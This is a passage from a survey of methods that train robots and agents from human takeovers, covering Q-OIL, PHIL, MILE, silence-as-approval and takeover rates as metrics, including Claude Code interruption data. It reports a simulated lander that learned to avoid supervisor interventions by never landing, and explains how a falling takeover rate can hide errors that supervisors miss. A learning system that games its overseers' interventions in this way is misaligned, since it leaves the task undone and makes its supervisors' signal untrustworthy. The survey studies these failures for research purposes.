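The team then used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained vision-language-action model on two tasks that needed two arms: putting a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack and pouring coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker. They compared it with a version that also combined reinforcement learning with copying but had no bonus, so the comparison is a fair test of the bonus.

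| | Without the bonus | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle task: success in 30 trials | 0% | 50% |
| Bottle task: takeovers during training | 36 | 17 |
| Bottle task: share of training under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Coffee task: success in 10 trials | 30% | 70% |
| Coffee task: share of training under human control | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The gain on the bottle task is too large to be due to chance in the trials, but the difference on the coffee task, 7 successes against 3, could be. Repeating the training runs might also give different results. On the bottle task, the number of takeovers fell by half, but the share of time under human control fell by only 28%. If the two training runs were equally long, the average takeover lasted about 50% longer with Q-OIL.

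The benefit also depends on the supervisor's skill. In simulations where the supervisor always succeeded, most methods did well, including HG-DAgger. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest supervisors, who succeeded on about half of their attempts.

### Comparing the correction with what the learner would have done

An ordinary log doesn't record what the learner would have done if the supervisor hadn't taken over. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does, called PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop). The operator wears a headset that shows the robot's next 1.5 seconds of planned movement in the real workspace, and takes over if the plan looks wrong, ideally before the robot makes a mistake.

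While the operator is in control, the policy makes a new plan every half second from the arm's current position. The headset shows these plans, but the robot doesn't carry them out. PHIL pairs each plan with the 30 steps the robot took from the same position, and trains the policy to prefer those steps to its own plan.

PHIL assumes that an operator who keeps control is rejecting the plan on display. It excludes the plan on display when the operator lets go, because letting go means that the operator accepts it. It also excludes any plan that doesn't have 30 recorded steps after it. Suppose the operator controls the arm from step 50 to step 84, the policy makes a plan every ten steps, and the recording continues past step 100:

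| Plan made at step | Steps paired with it | Does PHIL use it? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50–79 | Yes |
| 60 | 60–89 | Yes, though the last 5 steps are the learner's own |
| 70 | 70–99 | Yes, though the last 15 steps are the learner's own |
| 80 | None | No, because the operator accepted it |

The nine-step correction in the peg episode would produce no pairs, because the only plan made during it would still be on display when the supervisor let go. PHIL also usually leaves out the plan that prompted the takeover, because the policy made that plan before the operator took control.

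For training, PHIL uses the policy's ordinary imitation loss ℓ, which is low for movements that the policy readily produces. For each pair, it calculates

Δ = ℓ(rejected plan) − ℓ(executed steps)

and minimizes −log σ(βΔ). The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to Δ. The loss falls as the policy becomes more likely to produce the executed steps than the rejected plan. PHIL also keeps training on the original demonstrations. It doesn't have to divide blame among earlier actions, because both movements start from the same state and the robot never carried out the rejected one.

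#### What the rejected plans add

Jiang and colleagues tested PHIL on up to four tasks, such as folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer, with five episodes of corrections in each condition. For a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise, the average success rate was 70.3% with PHIL and 44.0% with HG-DAgger. For a pretrained vision-language-action model, the rates were 76.9% and 57.8%.

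HG-DAgger learned from corrections that operators made without a preview, so these comparisons varied both the data and the training method. The team separated the effects of the two in further tests of the diffusion policy, using the fewest demonstrations. The table averages the results over the four tasks. The policy averaged 16% before any corrections.

| Training method | Corrections without a preview | Corrections with a preview | Mixture |
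|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| PHIL | 31% | 54% | 12% |

The preview made little difference to HG-DAgger, and training against rejected plans helped only when operators had the preview. Without it, operators often step in after an error, so the executed steps begin with a recovery. PHIL may then teach the policy to prefer recovering to continuing the task.

PHIL did worse than the original policy when trained on the mixture, even though either kind of correction alone had improved it. HG-DAgger did best with the mixture and nearly matched PHIL's best result. Jiang and colleagues conclude only that the value of mixing depends on the training method. Until someone explains why PHIL got worse, copying corrections, as HG-DAgger does, looks like the safer choice for data from different kinds of takeover.

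A policy that learns from recovery movements can make them when nothing has gone wrong. In another test, the team counted these unnecessary recoveries. Policies trained with HG-DAgger made 214 in 120 successful episodes when the corrections came from operators without a preview, and 21 when the operators had one. Corrections made up a similar share of the training data in both cases, so the difference probably came from what the operators did.

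#### What the correction reveals and what its timing reveals

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) compare the information in a correction with the information in its timing. They trained value functions based on different assumptions, using 876 corrections from Wang and colleagues' 120-person study of the physical arm. One assumption was that each point on the corrected path was better than the matching point on the robot's planned path. Another was that the robot's behavior got steadily worse until the person stepped in.

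The value function based on the corrected path located the person's goal more accurately than the one based on timing, with an error of 0.07 against 0.16 on a measure of the distance between distributions. The timing-based function better predicted when a correction would come, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18. People's actions after taking over therefore seem to be better evidence of what they want, though the run-up is more useful for predicting when they will object. Comparing the two paths only as wholes gave a much larger goal error, 0.70, so much of the useful information seems to lie in where the paths differ. Wang and Fitzgerald haven't yet used these values to control a robot, so it is unclear how much the values would improve its behavior.

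### Blaming an aspect of the behavior

A robot that has a list of the aspects of a task that might matter can check which of them the person changed. *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2018) applies this approach to people pushing a robot arm while it works. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller account.

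The robot has a short list of features, such as how close it is to the table and how upright it holds a cup. Each feature has a weight, and the robot plans the path with the highest weighted total. If someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push to estimate the path the person wants. It then updates the weights θ:

θ_new = θ + α [Φ(path the person wants) − Φ(path the robot planned)]

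Φ gives the total of each feature along a path, and α is the learning rate. If the person's path is closer to the table than the robot's, closeness to the table gets more weight. The robot then replans, so one push can change how it does the rest of the task.

This makes the timing of the push less important, because the weights apply to every step. In the peg episode, a robot with a wrist-angle feature could learn from a push at step 50 that its weight on the angle was too low. It would then plan a different turn at step 30 of the next attempt, without having to identify step 30 as the source of the error. This works only if the wrong weights caused the mistake. If the camera had given the wrong position for the hole, changing the weights wouldn't help.

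#### One push, two features

People rarely change only one thing when they push a robot arm with several joints. Suppose someone pushes the arm down because it is carrying a cup too high, and accidentally tilts the cup. With a learning rate of 1, the weights might change like this:

| | Closeness to the table | Uprightness of the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the push | 0 | 0.5 |
| Change in the feature | +0.4 | −0.1 |
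| New weight if the robot updates both | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| New weight if the robot updates only one | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A robot that updates both weights learns to move lower, but also to put less weight on keeping the cup upright. The one-at-a-time method assumes that the person meant to change a single feature, so it updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. The features are on comparable scales, so the robot can compare the changes directly. The method fails when the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If the same push had lowered the arm by 0.2 and reduced uprightness by 0.3, the robot would have learned only to tilt the cup.

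In a simulation by Losey and colleagues, a simulated person who wanted the cup lower also tended to accidentally pull it toward their own body. They had to correct the robot on an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated all the weights, and 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time. The two methods performed identically when the simulated person pushed perfectly.

The results with 12 real participants were mixed. When the height and the cup angle were both wrong, the one-at-a-time robot learned better weights. When only the height was wrong, it was better at leaving the cup angle alone but worse at learning the correct height. This could have happened because some downward pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, though Losey and colleagues didn't test that explanation. Participants said they had to undo fewer unwanted changes with the one-at-a-time robot, but correcting it took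 about as much time and force. They also knew which method the robot was using, so they may have adjusted how they pushed.

#### Corrections the robot has no feature for

Both update rules assume that the robot's list of features includes whatever the person cares about. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who pushes the robot's arm away because it is too close to their body. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, so it detects only that the push moved the arm closer to the table, and wrongly learns to keep the arm low.

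Their solution is to check whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change the robot noticed. The robot calculates the smallest push u* that would have had the same effect on its features, and compares it with the actual push u:

β = k / [2 (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and β is high when the actual push was nearly as small as possible. Suppose there are two dimensions, and the smallest push that explains the change in height is 1 unit straight down:

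| Actual push | β | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit down, 0.3 sideways | 11.1 | The person wanted the arm lower |
| 1 unit down, 3 sideways | 0.11 | The person wanted something else |

The robot converts β into a probability that the push concerned a feature in its model, using recorded pushes whose purpose was known. It makes the full update if that probability is 1, no update if it is 0, and a partial update in between.

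Bobu and colleagues first recorded 12 people who each tried to change a specific feature. β was significantly higher when the robot's model included that feature. When the model left that feature out, the pushes still clearly changed the features it did include, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned the wrong things.

Twelve people then corrected a robot as it learned. When they corrected something outside the robot's list of features, the robot that checked whether a correction was relevant behaved significantly better than one that always updated. When the feature was on the list, the two did not differ significantly, so the relevance check did no measurable harm on these tasks.

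A low β can also mean that the person pushed clumsily, and then the robot ignores a useful correction. If a feature really is missing, ignoring the push keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson but doesn't teach it the right one, so the person will probably have to correct the same behavior again. In 2020, Bobu and colleagues extended the approach to full demonstrations in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations* (2023) points out that a robot that detects a missing feature can ask a person to teach it that feature. The paper also uses corrections to distinguish a missing feature from one the robot has learned badly.

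## What it means when nobody takes over

In the peg episode, the supervisor acts for nine steps and leaves the learner alone for the other 72. A method that learns only from the supervisor's actions ignores most of the episode. One way to use the other steps is to treat the supervisor's decision not to take over as approval. EIL does this explicitly with its good-enough labels. RLIF does it less obviously, by giving a reward of 0 to steps where the supervisor doesn't take over. That reward looks neutral, but it is the highest the learner can get because the only other reward is −1.

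### The case for silence as approval

Korkmaz and Bıyık argue that if a robot's owner chose not to step in, the robot's actions must have been good enough. Their example is a household robot that loads a dishwasher. It arrives from the factory with a mediocre policy, and its owner takes control only when it does something wrong or is about to.

The argument needs three premises: the supervisor was watching, could have acted, and would have acted if the behavior had been bad. At step 30 of the peg episode, the learner turned the wrist the wrong way and the supervisor did nothing. There are several possible reasons:

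| Reason for the silence | The supervisor at step 30 | What the learner can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough | Would have turned differently but thought this would work | The turn was tolerable |
| Best possible | Would have made the same turn | The turn is worth copying |
| Not noticed | Was looking away, or couldn't see the wrist | Nothing |
| Unable to act | Didn't have the controller in hand | Nothing |
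| Not worth the effort | Saw a small error and didn't want to interrupt | The error seemed minor |
| Waiting to see | Saw the error and hoped the learner would recover | Nothing yet |

Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the behavior was good enough. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives an example where knowing this isn't much use. In a simulated moon landing, the supervisor stops the craft if it descends too fast near the ground. A learner trained with RLIF avoided being stopped by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

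How much the learner can infer from the absence of a takeover depends on how strict the supervisor is. Only the best policy avoids takeovers if the supervisor objects to every action that differs from the best one, but many policies, including useless ones, avoid them if the supervisor objects only to one bad action in one state. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the absence of takeovers is by the largest difference in true reward between two policies that both minimize takeovers. When the difference is small, avoiding takeovers is nearly the same as doing the task well.

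The premise that the supervisor would have acted is also doubtful outside the laboratory. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) warns that ordinary drivers can't be expected to take over consistently. It still follows EIL in describing states without a takeover as good.

### How often a silent segment is bad

Suppose we divide a robot's record into 1,000 short segments, of which 200 are bad. The supervisor takes over in 70% of the bad segments and, by mistake, in 5% of the good ones. Nobody takes over in the remaining 60 bad segments and 760 good ones, so about 7% of the segments without a takeover are bad. The table compares this with two less attentive supervisors.

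| Bad segments caught | Silent segments that are bad | Segments with a takeover that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 of 820 (7%) | 140 of 180 (78%) |
| 30% | 140 of 900 (16%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| 5% | 190 of 950 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

The last supervisor takes over equally often in good and bad segments, so whether they take over is not evidence about the AI's behavior. For the other two, the absence of a takeover is evidence of good behavior, but it's weaker evidence than a takeover is of bad behavior. With the supervisor who catches 30% of bad segments, labeling every segment without a takeover as good would mislabel 140 of the 200 bad segments.

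What it means when nobody takes over also depends on how good the learner is. In the physical-arm study that compared a good robot with a poor one, people missed few of either robot's failures. But the poor robot failed so often that, at the study's average error rates, about 26% of its trials without a takeover would have been failures, compared with about 1% for the good robot. Treating silence as approval is therefore riskiest early in training, when the learner performs worst.

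Repeated episodes without a takeover are stronger evidence that a behavior is fine only if the supervisor's misses are independent. If they are, and the supervisor who catches 70% of errors lets the same behavior pass twice, the chance that it's bad falls to about 2%. But if the peg slips where the supervisor can't see it, the supervisor will miss it every time, and more episodes without a takeover add no evidence. One way to find such errors is to have someone later review a random sample of the segments where nobody took over.

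#### When nobody is watching

A supervisor who has left the room catches none of the bad segments. The learner in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018) therefore acts differently depending on whether someone is watching. While someone is, it spends about half its choices on actions that the person hasn't seen yet. When nobody is watching, it prefers actions that have already received more positive than negative feedback, and it doesn't count silence as positive feedback.

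In a simulated task of pushing a cup across a table, the simulated teacher paid attention during only 20 of 100 episodes. A learner that took the teacher's attention into account collected 44% more reward over the whole run than one that ignored it. With constant attention, the advantage fell to 6%. A test with ten people and a real robot showed no clear difference during the sessions. The experimenters fixed the periods of attention in advance, so the robot didn't have to detect whether anyone was watching.

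### MILE: a model of why people stay silent

Korkmaz and Bıyık's method, MILE (Model-based Intervention Learning), is meant to estimate how much can be learned from each moment when the supervisor doesn't take over. It models the supervisor's decision and then searches for a policy that would explain both when the supervisor takes over and when they don't.

The decision depends on what the supervisor expects the robot to do next, which Korkmaz and Bıyık call the supervisor's mental model of the robot. If the supervisor would choose action a in state s, the probability of a takeover is

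Φ(Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a′) − c).

The average is over the actions a′ that the supervisor expects from the robot, and c is the effort of taking over. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts any number to a probability. For example, 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and −2 becomes 2%. Statisticians call this a probit model.

Suppose the robot is moving quickly toward a glass jar at the edge of a counter. A person who expects it to hit the jar will probably take over, because that would be much worse than what they would do themselves. If the jar is plastic, a collision would do less harm, so the person is more likely to let the robot continue.

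#### How silent steps train the policy

MILE doesn't need to know the Q values. It assumes that the supervisor chooses better actions more often, with probabilities π_h(a | s) proportional to e^Q(s, a). The difference in value between two actions is then the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s).

A model of how the supervisor would act is therefore enough to predict when they will take over. MILE trains two neural networks together. One represents the supervisor's policy and becomes the robot's new policy. The other represents the mental model, and MILE discards it after training.

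For tasks with continuous movements, the training loss has two parts with equal weight:

- **When the supervisor takes over.** If p is the predicted probability of a takeover, the loss is −ln p on steps where the supervisor is in control and −ln(1 − p) on silent steps. This part trains both networks.
- **What the supervisor does.** On correction steps, the loss is −ln π(a_h | s), where a_h is the supervisor's action. This part trains only the policy.

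The predicted probability of a takeover is high when the policy strongly prefers some action to those the supervisor expects from the robot. If the supervisor does not take over, training can reduce the loss by moving the policy toward the expected actions or by changing the mental model. After a takeover, training moves the policy away from the expected actions and toward the correction.

#### High effort and mistaken expectations

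The effect of c and the supervisor's expectations is easiest to see at step 30 of the peg episode. Suppose the learner currently estimates that the supervisor's policy gives the correct turn a probability of 90% and the wrong turn 10%. The table shows MILE's estimated probability of a takeover, depending on which turn it assumes the supervisor expects with 90% confidence.

| | Supervisor expects the wrong turn | Supervisor expects the correct turn |
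|---|---|---|
| Taking over is easy (c = 1) | 76% | 20% |
| Taking over is hard (c = 3) | 14% | 0.2% |

When taking over is easy and the supervisor expects the wrong turn, it is surprising if they don't take over. Training can explain this by making the policy more tolerant of the wrong turn. Changing the policy's preference from 90–10 against the wrong turn to 50–50 would cut the loss on this step from 1.44 to 0.17. When taking over is hard (a high c), the same change would cut the loss only from 0.15 to almost zero. Steps without a takeover therefore count for less when c is high, as they should, because people put up with more when stepping in is a nuisance.

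MILE treats silence as acceptance of what the supervisor expected the robot to do, which isn't always what it did. The robot's actual action at that step doesn't appear in the formula. A supervisor who expects a correct turn is therefore likely to stay silent, even if the robot then makes a bad one.

This works only if MILE's version of the mental model is right. On the real robot, the mental model started from examples of the robot's initial behavior, and Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people predict the robot accurately. A supervisor who overestimates the robot breaks that assumption. MILE would then treat the lack of a takeover as if the supervisor had expected the wrong turn and allowed it, and would move the policy toward that turn.

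Someone also has to choose c by hand. The values in the experiments range from 3 to 150, mostly because the log-probabilities have different scales in different tasks, so c can't be read as a measure of human effort. The value of c also stays the same throughout a task, although a tired supervisor may need a stronger reason to step in than a fresh one.

#### Simulations, a robot and ten people

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on a simulated moon lander and on three simulated robot-arm tasks: opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. MILE trained on 15 episodes for each arm task and five for the lander. They adjusted c to keep takeovers below 30% of the data. MILE did best or tied for best on all four tasks, with HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius matching it on the lander.

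In a second test, MILE trained after every episode on the drawer and peg tasks. Within ten episodes, it succeeded as often as the expert policy that supplied the corrections, and then did better, while the other methods mostly fell short. The other methods normally start with expert demonstrations. When given some on the drawer task, the imitation methods became competitive with MILE, but they leveled off at about the expert's success rate.

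The simulated supervisors followed MILE's own takeover rule, with a mental model trained on 100 episodes of the initial policy, so they never looked away or waited to see if the robot would recover. The simulations therefore show that MILE can learn from the absence of a takeover when it is right about why the supervisor didn't take over, but they can't show whether it is right about people.

A person supervised a real robot arm as it tried to put an eight-sided block through the matching hole in a box. The initial policy, trained on 120 demonstrations, couldn't do the task. MILE reached an 80% success rate after four rounds, with a total of 12 episodes that included takeovers, while the imitation methods it was compared with improved little. This is encouraging, but none of the comparisons removes only the steps without takeovers from MILE, so we can't tell how much those steps contributed.

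Ten people then supervised the same task, after each watched three episodes of the initial policy to learn what to expect. They were in control for 30% to 40% of the time. MILE's model predicted their takeovers better than a baseline that always predicted silence, which would be right 60% to 70% of the time, and better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. Beating the neural network is the more impressive result, because it suggests the model's structure helps when data are scarce. But a good prediction of when people take over doesn't establish why they stay silent.

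Teegavarapu and colleagues list MILE's rule among the assumptions that their pilot study contradicts, since people responded to falling progress over several steps. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers measured the value of the learner's actual actions, whereas MILE's rule depends on the actions the supervisor expects. Someone who has watched a robot arm drift for nine steps may well expect it to keep drifting. MILE would need a mental model with a longer memory to capture this. Korkmaz and Bıyık themselves name the neglect of history as a limitation, giving the example of a person who waits for the robot to fail in a recoverable way before taking control.

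### Trainers whose silence means different things

MILE uses one rule for everyone. Research on people who train an agent with rewards and punishments suggests that the same silence can mean opposite things, depending on the trainer. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015), Loftin, Peng and colleagues had volunteers teach a cartoon dog to chase away rats that came from different sides of the screen. After each move, the trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. They sorted 227 training sessions by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct moves, and whether the trainer responded to more than half of the incorrect ones.

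| Habit | Correct move | Incorrect move | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually rewards | Usually punishes | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Usually rewards | Usually silent | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silent | Usually punishes | 6 |
| Inactive | Usually silent | Usually silent | 3 |

In more than half the sessions, then, silence usually meant the dog had made a mistake. The proportions depend heavily on who takes part. The researchers recruited some volunteers from dog-training groups, where rewarding good behavior and ignoring mistakes is a common method. When they paid online workers to train the same dog, 151 of 178 sessions were balanced and 25 were reward-focused.

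In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues explain why scoring silence as zero still leaves its meaning ambiguous. If a reward counts as +1 and a punishment as −1, zero is better than a punishment but worse than a reward, so it's unclear whether the learner should repeat the action or try another.

#### Working out a trainer's habit

Loftin and colleagues describe each trainer with two numbers: μ+, the chance of staying silent after a move that seems correct, and μ−, the chance of staying silent after one that seems incorrect. The trainer also misjudges a move with probability ε. The chance of silence is then

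(1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− after a correct move, and εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− after an incorrect one.

With ε = 0.05, a reward-focused trainer with μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9 stays silent after 14% of correct moves and 86% of incorrect ones. If a move had a 50% chance of being correct beforehand, silence lowers that chance to 14%. For a punishment-focused trainer with the two μ values swapped, silence raises it to 86%. For a balanced trainer, the chance stays at 50%.

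A learner that doesn't know the trainer's habit can infer it from feedback on moves it already knows are right or wrong. Suppose the three habits are equally likely at first, and the trainer stays silent after a move that earlier rewards have shown to be correct. The probability that the trainer is punishment-focused then rises from 33% to 78%. If the trainer is also silent after an unfamiliar move, the chance that the move was correct rises from 50% to about 75%. The researchers' algorithm, I-SABL, applies this reasoning to the whole feedback history and looks for the behavior that best explains it, averaged over the possible habits.

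They tested it with simulated trainers who taught an agent to reach a goal on a grid. The table shows the average number of steps before the agent identified the right behavior.

| What the agent assumes | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|
| The correct habit | 65 | 51 |
| Nothing, and infers the habit (I-SABL) | 69 | 76 |
| A balanced habit, so it ignores silence | 153 | 191 |
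| The opposite habit | Usually failed | Usually failed |

An agent that ignores silence learns two to four times more slowly than one that knows the trainer's habit, but an agent that misreads silence usually fails to learn the task. I-SABL also did better with real trainers, learning the dog task perfectly in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version that ignored silence. That study included many people with dog-training experience, and a learner can gain more from their silence.

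Trainers can also change habits during a session. In the first volunteer study, trainers ended 15% of sessions with a different habit from the one they started with, most often going from reward-focused to balanced. One participant let mistakes pass at first because the dog was new to the task, then punished them once it had learned. I-SABL assumes a fixed habit, so it would misinterpret some of this trainer's silences.

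A takeover resembles a punishment, and most takeover systems have no reward button, so silence should mean approval more often than it did with the cartoon dog. But supervisors differ in how much bad behavior they let pass. A learner could estimate this for each person from episodes with a known outcome, for instance by counting the failures they didn't interrupt. It could then give less weight to the silence of someone who rarely steps in.

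#### Telling people what their silence will mean

Another option is to agree beforehand on what silence means. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tried this with 26 people who judged the moves in videos of Pac-Man. The teachers pressed one button for a correct action and another for a bad one, and were silent 30% of the time. A learning program then used their judgments while it played 1,000 games.

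Half the teachers were later told that silence would count as no mistake, and the other half that it would count as room for improvement. The first instruction made teachers' feedback less useful. On one of the two boards, the program's average score was 371 with that instruction, compared with 413 with open-ended instructions and 354 without a teacher.

Treating silence as approval worked better than treating it as criticism, even for teachers who had been told that silence would count as criticism. But much of the benefit may have come from the quality of the play in the videos, whatever the teachers meant by their silence. The play was fairly good, and Cederborg and colleagues found that marking every action as good also worked better than marking every action as bad.

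### Overconfidence when takeovers come late

The altered EIL's failure on Highway is the clearest warning against treating the absence of a takeover as approval. Zhu and colleagues blame the failure on the labels that marked behavior as good. They describe the result as an "overly optimistic cost function", which gave risky driving a low cost because nobody had taken over in time.

When the supervisor takes over late, a segment can count as silent even though the supervisor caught the error in it. In the earlier calculation, suppose the supervisor still responds to 70% of bad segments, but half of these takeovers come after the segment has ended. The supervisor then interrupts only 35% of bad segments in time, and about 15% of the silent segments are bad. These mistaken labels are also systematic, since many of them cover the beginning of an error, where the learner most needs to change its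 behavior.

Silence may not have been the whole problem, though. The good labels excluded the 30 steps before each takeover, so only delays longer than that could have caused the harm directly. LfDI never labels silent steps as good, yet when its loss from noisy expert actions was removed, the car drove even faster and failed almost as often. A cost function with too few constraints can apparently produce the same overconfidence.

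The altered EIL also performed well at the roundabout and the intersection. The initial policy was especially poor on Highway, so a larger share of the driving without a takeover there was probably bad. LfDI's comparisons make a weaker assumption about the absence of a takeover, that one segment was less bad than another, which can be true even if both contain mistakes.

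## How often people take over, as a measure and as a training target

A single stretch without a takeover is weak evidence that a robot behaved well, but researchers often report how much people intervened over many stretches and treat a falling figure as a sign that training works. Some methods also train the learner to lower this figure. RLIF, for example, gives a reward of −1 for each takeover.

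### Counting takeovers and measuring time under human control

*I3L*, a system for correcting robots that move their arms, torso and wheels together, gives exact formulas for both common measures. Let hₜ be 1 if a human controls the robot at frame t and 0 otherwise. The number of takeovers in an episode is

K = h₀ + Σ (1 − hₜ₋₁) hₜ,

which adds one each time control passes from the robot to the human. The share of time under human control is

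F = (1/M) Σ hₜ,

where M is the number of frames measured. In the peg episode, the supervisor takes over once and acts for 9 of the 81 steps, so K is 1 and F is 11%.

The two measures can disagree about which robot is better. Here are two invented episodes of 100 seconds each:

| Episode | Takeovers | Share of time under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Six quick nudges of 2 seconds each | 6 | 12% |
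| One rescue of 30 seconds | 1 | 30% |

The second robot has fewer takeovers, but the human does a larger share of the work. The number of takeovers measures how often someone objected, which matters more for assigning blame than how much of the work the human did. In the Q-OIL bottle task, the bonus reduced the number of takeovers much more than the human's share of the work.

Small choices in equipment and analysis also affect the count, so two laboratories could get different counts from the same behavior. The I3L team leaves out takeovers shorter than 15 frames, or half a second. Their controller keeps the operator in charge for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after they let go, so two touches in quick succession count as one takeover.

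Counting takeovers per hour instead of per episode can make improvement look like decline. A robot that needs one takeover in each two-minute episode needs 30 an hour. If it learns to finish in one minute and still needs one takeover per episode, the hourly rate doubles to 60.

In the I3L experiments, the average number of takeovers per episode fell by 63.4% over four rounds of training on eight tasks. The share of time under human control fell by 69.5%, and the total time under human control fell by 72.0%. Total time fell more than the number of takeovers, so the typical takeover probably became about a quarter shorter. The team also tested the robots without any human help, and average success rose from 25.6% to 93.9%, which is the best reason to believe that the robots needed less help because they had improved.

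The averages don't show which parts of a task still cause trouble. When a robot had to put books in a basket, takeovers became much rarer around picking up the books, but many remained around lifting the basket, which requires both grippers.

How often people take over also depends on who is supervising. Three operators with different amounts of experience each trained a robot to hang up a mug. In the first round, they controlled it for 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of the time. After three rounds, their shares across all three were 11.8%, 19.9% and 14.7%. If the episodes were about equally long, the last two rounds averaged roughly 10%, 13% and 14%, so the second operator ended up close to the others. Some of that operator's drop may have come from practice with the controls.

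Neither measure includes the time people spend watching, which the I3L team names as a limitation of its figures. An operator who never takes over but has to stand by for the whole session still gives the robot their full attention.

### Why a falling rate is ambiguous

The takeover rate depends on the learner's errors and on the supervisor's response to them:

takeovers per hour = errors per hour × share of errors caught + unnecessary takeovers per hour.

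If a robot makes 12.5 errors an hour and the supervisor catches 80% of them, there are 10 takeovers. Several changes could reduce that to 5, even with no unnecessary takeovers:

| Situation | Errors per hour | Share caught | Takeovers per hour | Errors missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 12.5 | 80% | 10 | 2.5 |
| The robot improves | 6.25 | 80% | 5 | 1.25 |
| The supervisor pays less attention | 12.5 | 40% | 5 | 7.5 |
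| The robot gets worse and attention drops sharply | 25 | 20% | 5 | 20 |

The log looks the same in the last three rows, although the number of missed errors differs by a factor of 16.

Changes in people's standards can push the takeover rate the other way. In the physical-arm study by Wang and colleagues, people were more likely to correct a good robot than a poor one when it would have succeeded anyway, and less likely to let it fail. The table uses the study's average error rates to estimate how often people would correct each robot.

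| | Good robot | Poor robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that would fail without a correction | 25% | 75% |
| Trials that people correct | 32% | 67% |
| Share of corrections that are unnecessary | 23% | 1% |

The worse robot fails three times as often as the better one, but people correct it only about twice as often. If one person likewise became stricter as a robot improved, the takeover rate would understate the improvement.

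People also corrected the good robot sooner when its movements were direct or easy to read. The researchers report no such difference for movements that concealed the goal, perhaps because people need to recognize a problem before their standards can affect when they intervene.

The payment may have encouraged unnecessary corrections. The researchers told participants that they would earn more if more trials succeeded, so missing a failure could lower their pay, while an unnecessary correction took only a little effort. A supervisor on a fixed wage might let more doubtful movements continue.

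Wang and colleagues could separate the robot's errors from the supervisors' because they had planned every failure. Other teams could do something similar by occasionally inserting a harmless error and recording whether the supervisor responds. If the supervisor catches fewer of these errors over time, a falling takeover rate is no longer good evidence that the robot is improving.

### Interruptions of coding agents

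Experienced users of the software agent Claude Code interrupt it in more of its turns than new users do, but they also give it more freedom. Anthropic found that the share of sessions in which users let the agent act without step-by-step approval rose with experience from roughly 20% to more than 40%.

A higher rate per turn doesn't show that the agent behaved worse with experienced users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted, so longer turns give people more time to step in. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

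Inside the company, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. As with I3L, the higher success rate makes the drop in interventions more convincing. The higher success rate is weaker evidence than the robot tests, because Claude judged which tasks were hard and which succeeded, and people were still helping.

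An agent can also reduce interruptions by asking for help first. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. If a question replaces an interruption, the interruption rate falls, but the user may still have to give the same information.

Refusals are just as hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. The company interprets this as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them. It also acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, in which case a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The post argues for a setting that asks for permission less often, so Anthropic has a reason to favor the first explanation.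 The approval rate alone can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't measure how users respond to dangerous requests.

### Strict and lax supervisors

If few takeovers are a sign of success, a supervisor might try to take over as little as possible during training. Spencer and colleagues tested this in their driving simulation for EIL, using five cost thresholds for the simulated supervisor's takeovers, from −1 (very strict) to 1 (very lax). They measured how well the learner drove after 200 steps.

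A threshold in the middle worked best. The strict supervisor took over so early that the learner rarely made mistakes or reached unfamiliar positions, and the training became more like behavioral cloning. Taking over so early also used more of the supervisor's time. The lax supervisor almost never took over, so the learner got few corrections and little sign that anything was wrong.

This result is partly due to how the team measured errors. They compared the learner's actions with the supervisor's preferred action, whatever the takeover threshold. A lax supervisor accepts actions that this measure counts as poor, so a learner could satisfy that supervisor completely and still score badly. Excessive tolerance is especially harmful with EIL, because EIL labels most of the tolerated steps as good enough. HG-DAgger doesn't use those labels, so its best threshold could be different. The strict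 supervisor's learner might also catch up with more than 200 steps.

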